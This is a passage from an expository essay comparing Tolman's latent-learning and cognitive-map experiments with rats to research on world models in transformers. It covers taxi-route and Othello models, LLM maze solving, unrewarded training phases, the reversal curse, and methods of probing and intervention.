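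In the taxi study, a turn counted as permitted if the model gave it a probability above 1%. The merging score below is how often, on average, the model treated two histories as equivalent when they led to the same state. The separating score is the average share the model recognised of the continuations that distinguish one state from another.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded | Merging | Separating | Legal routes, 10% detours | Legal routes, 75% detours |
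|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The ordinary tests hardly distinguish the three models, but the separating test predicts which of them will cope with detours. The merging test is harder to interpret, because the random-walk model failed it half the time yet coped with detours except when they were most frequent.

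### A faithful map and a lost driver

To see what map the random-walk model might be using, Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 routes and drew the streets those routes implied. They kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

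Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then shifted the encoded position to a different intersection, one move from the destination, and checked whether the model chose the turn that led to the destination from there. It did so in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

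The evidence that the model has stored the streets is good but less complete. The researchers inserted the code for one intersection and gave the model a direction. The intersection whose code then grew most was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of the streets they tested. The model also encodes the compass direction of its destination. When the researchers removed this information, the model's turns remained legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

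A model with such a map can still drive down streets that don't exist because, according to Beckmann and colleagues, it sometimes fails to track its location. The model packs 4,516 intersection codes into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the codes for other intersections interfere. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map.

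This also casts doubt on the merging test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection. The model's activations encoded the correct intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still encoded where both histories had ended.

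To test whether the model failed because it lost its place, the researchers corrected its position after every move by adding the code for the true intersection. This removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns in the map-drawing test, but only a third of the failures in the merging test and a quarter of those in the hardest detour test, where success rose from 63% to 72%. The correction may have been too weak, but on this evidence, losing its place explains only part of the model's detour failures.

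*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models (2025)* repeated the taxi tests using only destinations at distances similar to those in training, so that trouble with planning a long trip would not be mistaken for an incoherent map. It also found that adding layers to the model helped much more than making its activations longer.

### Does wandering teach a better map?

The defence of the random-walk model doesn't extend to the others. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. These figures count how many intersections pass a strict threshold, so rarely visited corners weigh as much as busy ones, and the figures can be far lower than the original study's probe accuracies of over 90% without contradicting them. Both models encoded the direction of the destination but not much of a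 map, which is enough until something pushes the taxi off the usual route.

A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a model trained on such paths gets no practice at recovering from one. Random walks go down streets that no efficient driver would take and reach each corner from many sides. However, the random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and was trained on about 30 times as many routes. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but it coped no better with detours. The kind of route therefore probably matters, though the study didn't compare models trained on equal numbers of routes.

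Othello shows a similar pattern. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello-GPT models. The one trained on random games was good at telling whether two sequences of moves led to the same position, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed as soon as they introduced detours. It, too, had far less training data.

Baumgartner and colleagues found the same contrast in small models that navigated grids. The model trained on random walks used simple rules of thumb after only a few moves and something like a map after more. The models trained to reach goals kept relying on the directions they had been given.

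A map is also of little use without a way to search it. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on random walks through a room of 300 squares that had only four different appearances. The model had to use its past moves to tell identical-looking squares apart, and it learned to predict almost perfectly what it would see next. But it could only find a route between two squares by generating sequences of moves and checking where they led, and the number of sequences it might need to try grew exponentially with the distance.

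The researchers then made the transformer compress its activations into a limited set of codes, and counted how often each code followed another after each move. This gave them a graph of the room, which an ordinary search program could use to find short routes. Without the graph and the search program, the standard transformer was in much the same position as Guthrie's rat, which had knowledge of the maze but no way to turn it into action.

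### Planets without gravity

A detour changes the route but not the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on one task would use the same underlying structure to learn another. Their main example was astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometry alone, while Newton's laws explained the orbits and could also be applied to questions about forces.

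The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

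In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions of the strength of the force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five did not even contain the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law from the same data, so the program could have found it.

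The model had enough information to work out the force. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit doesn't reveal the mass, but the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the model only had to adjust those values for distance, which it should have managed if it had learned to use the inverse-square law. The network doesn't necessarily compute the strange formulas, because the program that produced them only searched for the best fit to poor predictions. It is safer to conclude that the model could predict orbits without having learned anything about gravity that it could readily use for forces.

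Vafa and colleagues ran a more abstract version of this test with Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other games, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer when two games reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer on identical boards and 0.62 for giving different answers on different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

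By this measure, training on Othello had not helped. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models to predict which player had more discs, the trained transformer was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%. Arbitrary labels may be an unfair test of a model that represents the board square by square, because such a model would naturally give similar answers for boards that differ in only a few squares.

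The researchers think this happens because the models group together boards with the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. They consider this useful because confusing two such intersections doesn't immediately lead to an illegal turn. Their model also had a detailed map, so grouping is not evidence that a model lacks one.

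### Mazes described in words

The taxi models had to learn the streets during training. Most tests of general-purpose language models put the whole maze in the prompt, so they measure how well a model plans with a map it is given and show very little about what it has stored.

In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 written descriptions of grids no larger than ten by ten, each with one route to the goal. They then tested it on grids of up to twenty by twenty. The model failed on the larger grids if it had learned to give only the answer, or to trace the correct path before answering.

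The model did better after learning to write out the whole search, including dead ends, and then trace the route back. It still succeeded more than 40% of the time on grids well beyond the most complex ones in training. Prompting for such a search without the extra training was not enough. Kim and colleagues call the written search a cognitive map, but writing out a search is closer to using a map than to having one.

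Newer models search in writing without this special training, and many of the older failures have disappeared. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found a valid route on every easy, normal and hard grid when it had full information, while the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed as the grids became more complex. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of 100 mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them.

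Rodríguez Salgado found that the models usually turned the picture into a grid of text and then listed possible paths step by step, even when he told them not to. Without an extra allowance for written reasoning, no model solved more than 15% of the mazes. On ten very hard 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at a medium setting solved only four because it ran out of room to write.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes when given pictures but 90% when given the correct text grid, so most of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Those errors are weak evidence about whether the model can plan or build a map.

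Even in text, the format matters. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described the same mazes either as a list of connected squares or as rows of characters. When instructed to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes from the list but only 34% from the rows. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78% from the list with such instructions and almost none without them. An answer had to match one particular path even if the maze had several, but this rule applied to both formats, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. A model that turned either description into the same internal map should have been less sensitive to the format.

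Li and colleagues also asked each model four questions about distances in a maze, and the last repeated the first. The models worked out the answer again instead of reusing it, which the researchers take as a sign that the models don't accumulate spatial knowledge. The argument seems weak because the models still had access to the maze and didn't need to remember.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested models on navigation puzzles whose routes also had to obey several interacting rules. The best model, the openly available GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16% of the puzzles, while people solved 98%. The paper attributes most of the difficulty to the rules, because an ordinary search program handled the navigation easily.

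### Old failures and current ones

The collapse after a single detour occurred in small networks trained only on efficient taxi routes, and the failure to recover Newton's law occurred mainly in a small network trained only on orbits. We shouldn't assume that either failure would occur in a large language model, whose training text covers both streets and gravity.

Larger models show some signs of similar weaknesses, but the evidence is mostly old or slight. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution but scored only 21% on the merging test. When two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it often accepted different further statements after each set. The best merging score was 53%, from a version of Qwen 1.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

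In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and ten true values of the force on it, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to apply it.

In the 2026 tests, more recent systems depended on format, on writing out their search and on having enough room for it. These are limits on planning, and a system with a map could still have them, just as a person might need pencil and paper to solve a large maze.

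### How good does a map have to be?

By Vafa and colleagues' very strict standard, a model recovers the map only if it permits every legal sequence of turns and no illegal ones. This is sensible for a navigation program, but a rat with a mostly accurate map of a maze would fail. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a weaker definition, which requires a model to encode only the present state. The random-walk taxi model has a world model by that definition, and changing its encoded position changes its turns as it should.

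A map can also be local, like the separate links that Qin and colleagues found in language models. But a model has to combine these links each time it answers a question, and errors become more likely as the chain gets longer. The taxi results illustrate this. Even if each turn were legal 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about two-thirds of 40-turn routes would have no illegal turns.

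Defenders of these models can also point out that rats usually failed to take the shortcut in the sunburst maze. If that failure is weak evidence that rats lack a map, a failed detour should not be decisive evidence that a transformer lacks one.

But the rats took real paths that were not the shortcut, while the taxi models chose streets that did not exist. Walls stop a rat from making that mistake, and the rat can look around to find out where it is. The taxi model has only its list of past turns. A fairer comparison would use rats running in the dark, or tell the model after each turn which streets it can take next.

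## Do language models learn without reward in Tolman's sense?

Blodgett and Tolman left the end box empty so that a rat's runs would be unrewarded, or nearly so. An equivalent condition is harder to find for a language model, because an automatic procedure corrects it after every token during training. Whether the model's learning can count as latent depends partly on whether that correction is a kind of reinforcement.

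*Phasor Agents* (2026), a study of networks of simulated oscillators, names two signs of latent learning in an artificial agent. The agent should be competent as soon as a reward appears, before any rewarded trials, and it should do well on routes it never took while exploring. The agents explored for 80 episodes with no external reward. When a goal appeared, the best version succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a version without a sleep-like phase. But the agents received curiosity signals and a small penalty for every step, and a reinforcement theorist could call both reinforcement.

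### Is a prediction error a reward?

Next-token training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 0.9, the loss is 0.1.

This looks a good deal like reinforcement. The model makes a response, feedback follows, and the correct response becomes more likely in that context. The mathematics is similar too. Imagine a program that guesses one token according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p. A small change in the weights affects p and log p in the same direction, because

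gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

For any one token, then, increasing the expected reward and reducing the loss change the weights in the same direction. Training on the reward takes smaller steps when the model assigns the correct token a low probability p. If p is 0.1, the step is a tenth as large. On this view, a language model receives reinforcement far more often than a rat does.

On the other hand, the next token in a text is the same whatever the model predicted, whereas a rat gets food only if it reaches the right box. When its prediction is corrected, the model learns what follows what, which is what Tolman thought a rat learns by wandering. A rat in a maze without food must also make wrong predictions, since it can't know what is round a corner until it looks. The claim that every such error is reinforcement can't be tested, any more than the claim that exploration is itself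 a reward.

If the correction counts as reinforcement, Othello-GPT's board is not an example of latent learning, but it can still be a world model. Tolman and Gleitman's rats found food on every training run, yet still showed that they had linked each turn with the box it led to. If the correction is only exposure, every language model learns without reward. That would not favour Tolman, because Guthrie and the frequency theorists could also accept learning without reward.

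A more useful question is whether a model learns things that its training task did not require and can use them when a new task does. One example is the Othello model that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned to predict which player had more discs. Its original training did not require a count, yet it did much better than an untrained network, much as Haney's rats did better than controls after living in the maze. Othello-GPT's board representation doesn't qualify, because it helps the model predict legal moves.

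### Rewarding every answer

Researchers use "reward" more narrowly for the scores that a program gives a language model's answers in a later stage of training. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed these scores for the first part of that stage and reported that the models showed latent learning.

They used a common method called group relative policy optimisation. For each maths question, the model writes four answers, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others. The method then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

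advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about 1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. Training makes tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely. A penalty helps keep the model close to a reference model.

In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set every advantage to 1. They then introduced real rewards and compared these models with ones rewarded from the start. The table gives each model's best average score on six maths benchmarks.

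| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without scores, and all six ended slightly higher with the unrewarded phase than without it. But "unrewarded" is a doubtful name for this phase. If no answer had earned a reward, every answer would have equalled the group's average, and the method would not have favored any of them. Instead, every answer was given an advantage of 1, as if it were better than average. The nearest equivalent for a rat would be food at the end of every alley, including the blind ones.

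Two effects may explain why the unrewarded phase helped. Equal encouragement for all answers should cancel out on average, because the model writes each answer about as often as its own probabilities predict. But the published formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. If the researchers' code follows the formula, the unrewarded phase contains a hidden reward for short answers. Chance may matter too, because a style that the model happens to use slightly more often gets more encouragement and becomes more common still. Both effects could make answers more regular and easier for a program to grade without improving the model's mathematics.

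The scores before training also suggest that something other than mathematical ability limited the models' performance. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smallest Llama model scored 26.8, the middle one 45.6 and the largest only 23.0. After the unrewarded phase, the largest scored 64.4. It could probably already solve many of the problems but failed to present its answers in the expected form.

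Xiong and colleagues found something similar when models operated computer and phone screens. On one benchmark, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights chose the right type of action 38.3% of the time before training and 67.3% after the unrewarded phase, but its success rate at completing steps rose only from 27.3% to 31.4%. A version with 7 billion weights improved little on that benchmark and got slightly worse on some others.

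If this is right, the models illustrate the learning-performance distinction, but the learning happened before the experiment began. Tolman's rats learned the maze during their unrewarded runs, by seeing where the alleys led. In the maths task, the models received only the questions and their own answers, with no feedback to show when an answer was wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the unrewarded phase improves performance, or at least does not harm it. But they assume that the tokens the current model favours more than the reference model did are the better ones, which is most of what they need to explain. The two models are normally identical when training begins, and in that case the formula in the proof leaves the model unchanged.

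The advantage of the full schedule over rewards throughout is also small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points, and the averages give two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 questions as much weight as the larger ones. The Llama model with 3 billion weights did worse on three of the four larger benchmarks after the full schedule, and its average rose only because it solved two more questions on each of the small ones. For the smallest Qwen model, five more correct answers on the small benchmarks account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

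The table reports each model's best average during training, which also favours schedules that had more chances to produce a lucky score. The maths settings specify 500 steps for each kind of training, so the models given both kinds may have trained for twice as long.

Latent learning became famous because Tolman and Honzik's late-rewarded rats improved suddenly after one meal. Even a reliable advantage in the models' best scores would not show a similar jump, because best scores don't measure how quickly the models improved. To test for one, we would need to compare the models after their first few rewarded updates. Xiong and colleagues suggest that unrewarded exploration leads to more coherent internal representations, but they did not use probes or interventions to check.

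### Learning what an action leads to

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach closer to exploring a maze. The agents are language models that, for instance, use websites. Such an agent usually learns by imitating an expert, so its training data don't show what would have happened if it had clicked on something else.

The researchers had the agent try other actions at each point in the expert's demonstrations and recorded what happened next. They then trained the agent to predict these results without telling it which actions were good. For example, an agent booking a flight might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. After this training, the agent learned to imitate the expert as usual.

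Zhang and colleagues report that this improved on imitation alone across eight environments, could match it with at most half of the expert's demonstrations, and gave later training with rewards a better start. Unlike the models in Xiong and colleagues' maths task, these agents received new information about their surroundings. They learned which situation follows from a given situation and action, which is the kind of link Tolman thought a map contained.

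But the agents explored only from points on the expert's route, as if an experimenter had carried a rat along the correct path and let it look into each side alley. They also trained on more data, since the record of their own actions could be up to ten times the size of the expert's demonstrations. Better performance on the same kinds of task doesn't show that the agents had a map they could use for a new goal.

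### Wandering and seeking goals

Baumgartner and colleagues examined the internals of their models. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, on four-by-four grids whose squares had random two-letter names. The names changed with every example, so a model had to work out each grid from the walk it was given instead of memorising one layout.

One model learned to predict every step of random walks 120 steps long. The other two received a walk through the grid as background, then a start and a goal, and learned to write a shortest route between them. The background walks for the first of these two visited every square exactly once. The researchers made the second by training the first further, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as background.

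The random-walk model nearly always chose a legal move after two or three steps, when it could go back the way it had come. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and recovered to more than 96% after 30. A linear probe for the coordinates of squares had an R² of 0.15 at the first layer and 0.93 at the eighth.

The researchers tested at which layer the model stopped needing the activations for the earlier direction words. They set all of these activations to zero at one layer and asked the model to complete a loop. For example, after going north, west and south, a step east should bring it back to its starting square. With loops of 4 to 12 steps, the model almost always failed if they zeroed the activations in the early layers, and always succeeded if they did so at the eighth layer or later. By then it had evidently moved the information it needed to other activations.

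In the goal-directed models, by contrast, accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers erased the directions at later and later layers, and the models still relied on the directions in the last layers. The first goal-directed model also represented squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid almost identically, and it failed completely when the background walk had an unfamiliar length. Training with random walks as background made the third model much more flexible, but it still depended on the directions.

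These results are suggestive, but the comparison between the models is not quite fair. The researchers tested the random-walk model on loops and the others on shortest paths, which may require a model to rely on the original walk for longer. Erasing the directions shows only that the information had moved. The researchers did not alter the coordinates the probe found, so we don't know whether the model used them.

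The training signals also differed. The random-walk model got an error signal for every step of its walks, while the goal-directed models got one only for the paths they wrote, not for the background walk. If an error signal is a reward, the random-walk model received more reward for learning the layout. It counts as the unrewarded learner only if "reward" means reaching a goal.

Tolman thought that too much practice on one route would leave a rat with a narrow map. The goal-directed models fit this only loosely, because they practised one kind of task on a million different grids rather than repeating one route. The taxi model trained on shortest paths is a closer parallel, since it learned efficient routes through the same streets. The third model's middle layers still contained a noisy version of the grid, so it may also have kept some knowledge of the layout that it didn't use, as Packard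 and McGaugh's well-trained rats did.

### Things passed on the way to something else

In *Latent Learning: Episodic Memory Complements Parametric Learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly fail at latent learning, which they define as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but may be useful for a future one. Their conclusion is almost the opposite of Xiong and colleagues'.

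Their simplest example is a model that has learned from its training text that Plato taught Aristotle. It can answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it often cannot answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the original sentence is in the prompt. Other researchers had named this failure the reversal curse. The model can recall the fact and can reverse a fact it has just read, but it often can't reverse a fact it has to recall from training.

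Lampinen and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. In one test, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each assigning code symbols to the same 40 input symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in the examples of encoded messages. The models could recite these definitions and use those pairs when the definition was in the prompt. When it wasn't in the prompt, they scored close to zero on messages made of those pairs.

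In another test, the models learned 20,000 invented facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. They again scored close to zero on the 200 they had not seen reversed, despite 19,800 examples of how to reverse a fact.

The researchers then added a memory that put past training examples back into the prompt. At least one was relevant, and the rest were usually distractors. With it, the models did very well on both tests. Irrelevant examples didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches. The models also needed training in using information within a single document. Without that training, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even when the prompt included the right example.

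This shows how much a good memory would help, but the researchers chose the relevant examples themselves. A rat or a person has to find the right memory among thousands without help, and that is a large part of the problem.

The last test was closest to Tolman's. Agents moved through simulated mazes containing 20 objects and could see only the squares near them. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training. The agents passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. One version trained agents with rewards in 3,072 mazes, and another trained them to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. In both versions, the agents were much worse at finding the other five objects than the 15 training goals.

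The agents probably had not ignored the objects, because their training also required them to reproduce or predict what they saw. Memories of earlier trips improved their performance, but it remained well below the level for familiar goals. In the imitation version, the researchers had to choose memories of trips that started near the agent's current position, which helped the agent considerably with the route.

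Lampinen and colleagues call this a gap between artificial and natural intelligence, and cite the experiments in which rats explored while neither hungry nor thirsty. But their agents were always pursuing some other goal, which makes them more like the thirsty rats that ran past food on their way to water. Most experiments of that kind found no latent learning either, so the gap may be smaller than Lampinen and colleagues suggest.

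Networks do sometimes succeed. When the invented facts formed a realistic system of categories, even models without the added memory could often use associations to infer a missing fact, such as that a kind of bird probably has wings. In earlier work, a model learned from separate documents that a certain chatbot answers in German and that a certain company makes it. The model could then answer in German when asked to act as that company's AI. Lampinen and colleagues think associations might explain this result too, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

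### Searching for what was learned

A larger model that reasons in writing can recover some of this information without an added memory. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used rewards to train it to think through what it remembered before answering. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts that it had learned in the same way but that were never used in the reward training.

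Pure reversals remained difficult. The model learned the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and then had to name the person who fitted a description. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. Training the model to think helped, but it still did much worse than a model with the documents in its prompt. In a successful case, the model trained to think recalled one name after another, checked the description that went with each, and stopped when it found a match. It was still going from name to description, as it had learned to, and had not learned the reverse. This method requires the model to recall both the right name and the correct description, and often one of these steps failed.

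The second set of facts parallels latent learning more closely than Xiong and colleagues' schedule does. The model learned those facts before anyone rewarded it for reasoning about what it knew, and the rewards concerned other facts, so they could not have taught it the answers. Some of what the model failed to show after ordinary fine-tuning was therefore already in its weights.

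## What can be inferred from behaviour, decoding and intervention?

Tolman and Honzik's late-rewarded rats knew something about the maze before they found food, and Gemini's weights held facts that the model could not use until it learned to search its memory. Such evidence supports the conclusion that a learner had acquired more than it showed, but doesn't establish what form the knowledge took. The rats could have stored a chain of turns, and Gemini seems to have stored its facts in one direction only.

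To rule out the possibility that a rat is repeating a learned chain of turns, an experimenter has to make the practised turns useless as a guide. Tolman and Gleitman did this by rewarding both turns equally. A comparable test for a language model is a question that it can't answer by reciting what it read and must answer without writing out a search. Gemini failed this test on pure reversals.

Success on a new route is better evidence of a map than success on a practised one, because the learner can't be repeating a practised sequence. But a rat may also succeed by running towards a cue such as Tolman's lamp, or by keeping track of its own movements. A taxi model trained on random walks may have learned which turns are usually possible after certain other turns. The experimenter can move the lamp before the test, or change the position encoded in the model, and predict where the rat or the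 model will go.

We can infer less from failure on a new route. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, note that linguists attribute many of people's mistakes to limits of memory or attention rather than ignorance of grammar. Millière and Buckner think some of language models' mistakes might be explained in a similar way, but only with independent evidence for the explanation. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas tested whether the taxi model failed because it had lost track of where it was, and found that this explained only some of the failures.

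### What decoding and intervention add

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. The mere presence of the information means little. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) relies on a mathematical result called the data-processing inequality:

I(activations; property) ≤ I(input; property)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A network can't add information about a property that was missing from its input, and the two sides are equal if we can reconstruct the input from the activations. Since a list of Othello moves determines the state of the board, even an untrained network that scrambled the moves without losing any would contain all the information about the board. Training can only make that information easier to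 extract.

The probe therefore needs a baseline, meaning information that is already easy to get elsewhere. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what activations add to it. For Llama-2's map of the world, the obvious baseline is the static word vectors that Barenholtz used.

Information that can be decoded more accurately than the baseline may still have no effect on a system's behaviour. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

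An intervention can show that altering a state changes behaviour, but the researcher may have altered something else as well, because one activation carries information about many properties. A very strong intervention makes this more likely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes a pattern in one of Anthropic's Claude models that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The pattern affects the output, but its effect at that strength is a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use. The changes to single discs in Othello-GPT are better evidence because their predicted effects were more specific.

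Finally, a learner may do better on a new task because of what it learned on an old one, but the reason could be trivial, such as being used to the apparatus. Sutherland and Linggard controlled for this well with rats that had experienced a pool in another room. The test of the Othello model that learned to predict which player had more discs used a weaker control, an untrained network. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of games on the same squares, but with different rules for turning discs over.

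| Evidence | What it supports | Strongest remaining rival | Further test | Rat case | Model case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without reward | The learner had acquired more than it showed | A stored chain of responses, perhaps built by hidden rewards | Practise all routes equally, then change the value of one goal elsewhere | Late-rewarded rats improved after one meal | Gemini used facts it had learned before rewards for reasoning about other facts |
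| Success on a new route | The learner isn't repeating one sequence | A cue near the goal, path integration, or rules based on recent turns | Move the cue or the encoded position and predict the new route | 19 of 53 rats took path 6, though most repetitions failed | The random-walk taxi model coped with most detours |
| Decoding | Activity contains information that a simple rule can extract | The input offers it just as readily, or the learner doesn't use it | Compare with a baseline, then intervene | Place cells reveal a rat's position | Linear probes recover the Othello board |
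| Intervention | The altered state affects behaviour | The change also disturbed something else | Make many changes with different predicted results, and check other properties | Silencing the hippocampus removed a preference for a place | Changing a disc's owner changed the predicted legal moves |
| Generalisation to a new task | Earlier learning helps | General familiarity, or learning during the new task | Give controls equal experience of a different layout or set of rules | Rats that had learned the wrong platform location soon overtook rats new to the pool | An Othello model learned to compare disc counts better than an untrained one |

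### When does an activation represent something?

Philosophers often start from the idea that representations carry information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. Language models face no special obstacle to carrying information about the world, but representing the world takes more than that, because a representation, such as a map, can be mistaken. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, information can't be mistaken, since something can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

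*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes that an activation pattern represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

She turns each criterion into a test. A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test for use, a researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe predicts the property with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the system uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way.

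An example that Harding credits to a referee shows why the last requirement matters. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher has removed the information that the subject is singular, the two should end up at about 50% each. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions might be worse, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

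Researchers can test for misrepresentation by starting with a mistake the model makes. Suppose a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a probe suggests that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this misrepresentation caused the mistake, changing the activation to encode a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

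No one can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding treats these tests as ideals that experiments approach to different degrees. She also calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops her misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that she ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

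### World models and tiers of understanding

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model without mentioning error. In a slightly simplified form, their definition is

g(F(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is the game so far, α turns it into a list of moves, F is the part of the network that turns the list into activations, and g is the probe. On the other side of the equation, φ is a simple description of the game, such as the position on the board. The equation means that applying the probe to the activations gives the same board as looking at the game. In practice, it only has to hold approximately.

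Without further conditions, this definition would include some trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work is needed to show that the map Gurnee and Tegmark decoded was learned in this sense. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the output. If a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative represents that distinction internally, the representation isn't emergent, because the distinction can be read directly from the output.

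They call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive, and fixing that neuron's value made the network write positive or negative text, depending on the value chosen. The neuron didn't determine each character, so the model of the reviewer's mood was causal but not complete.

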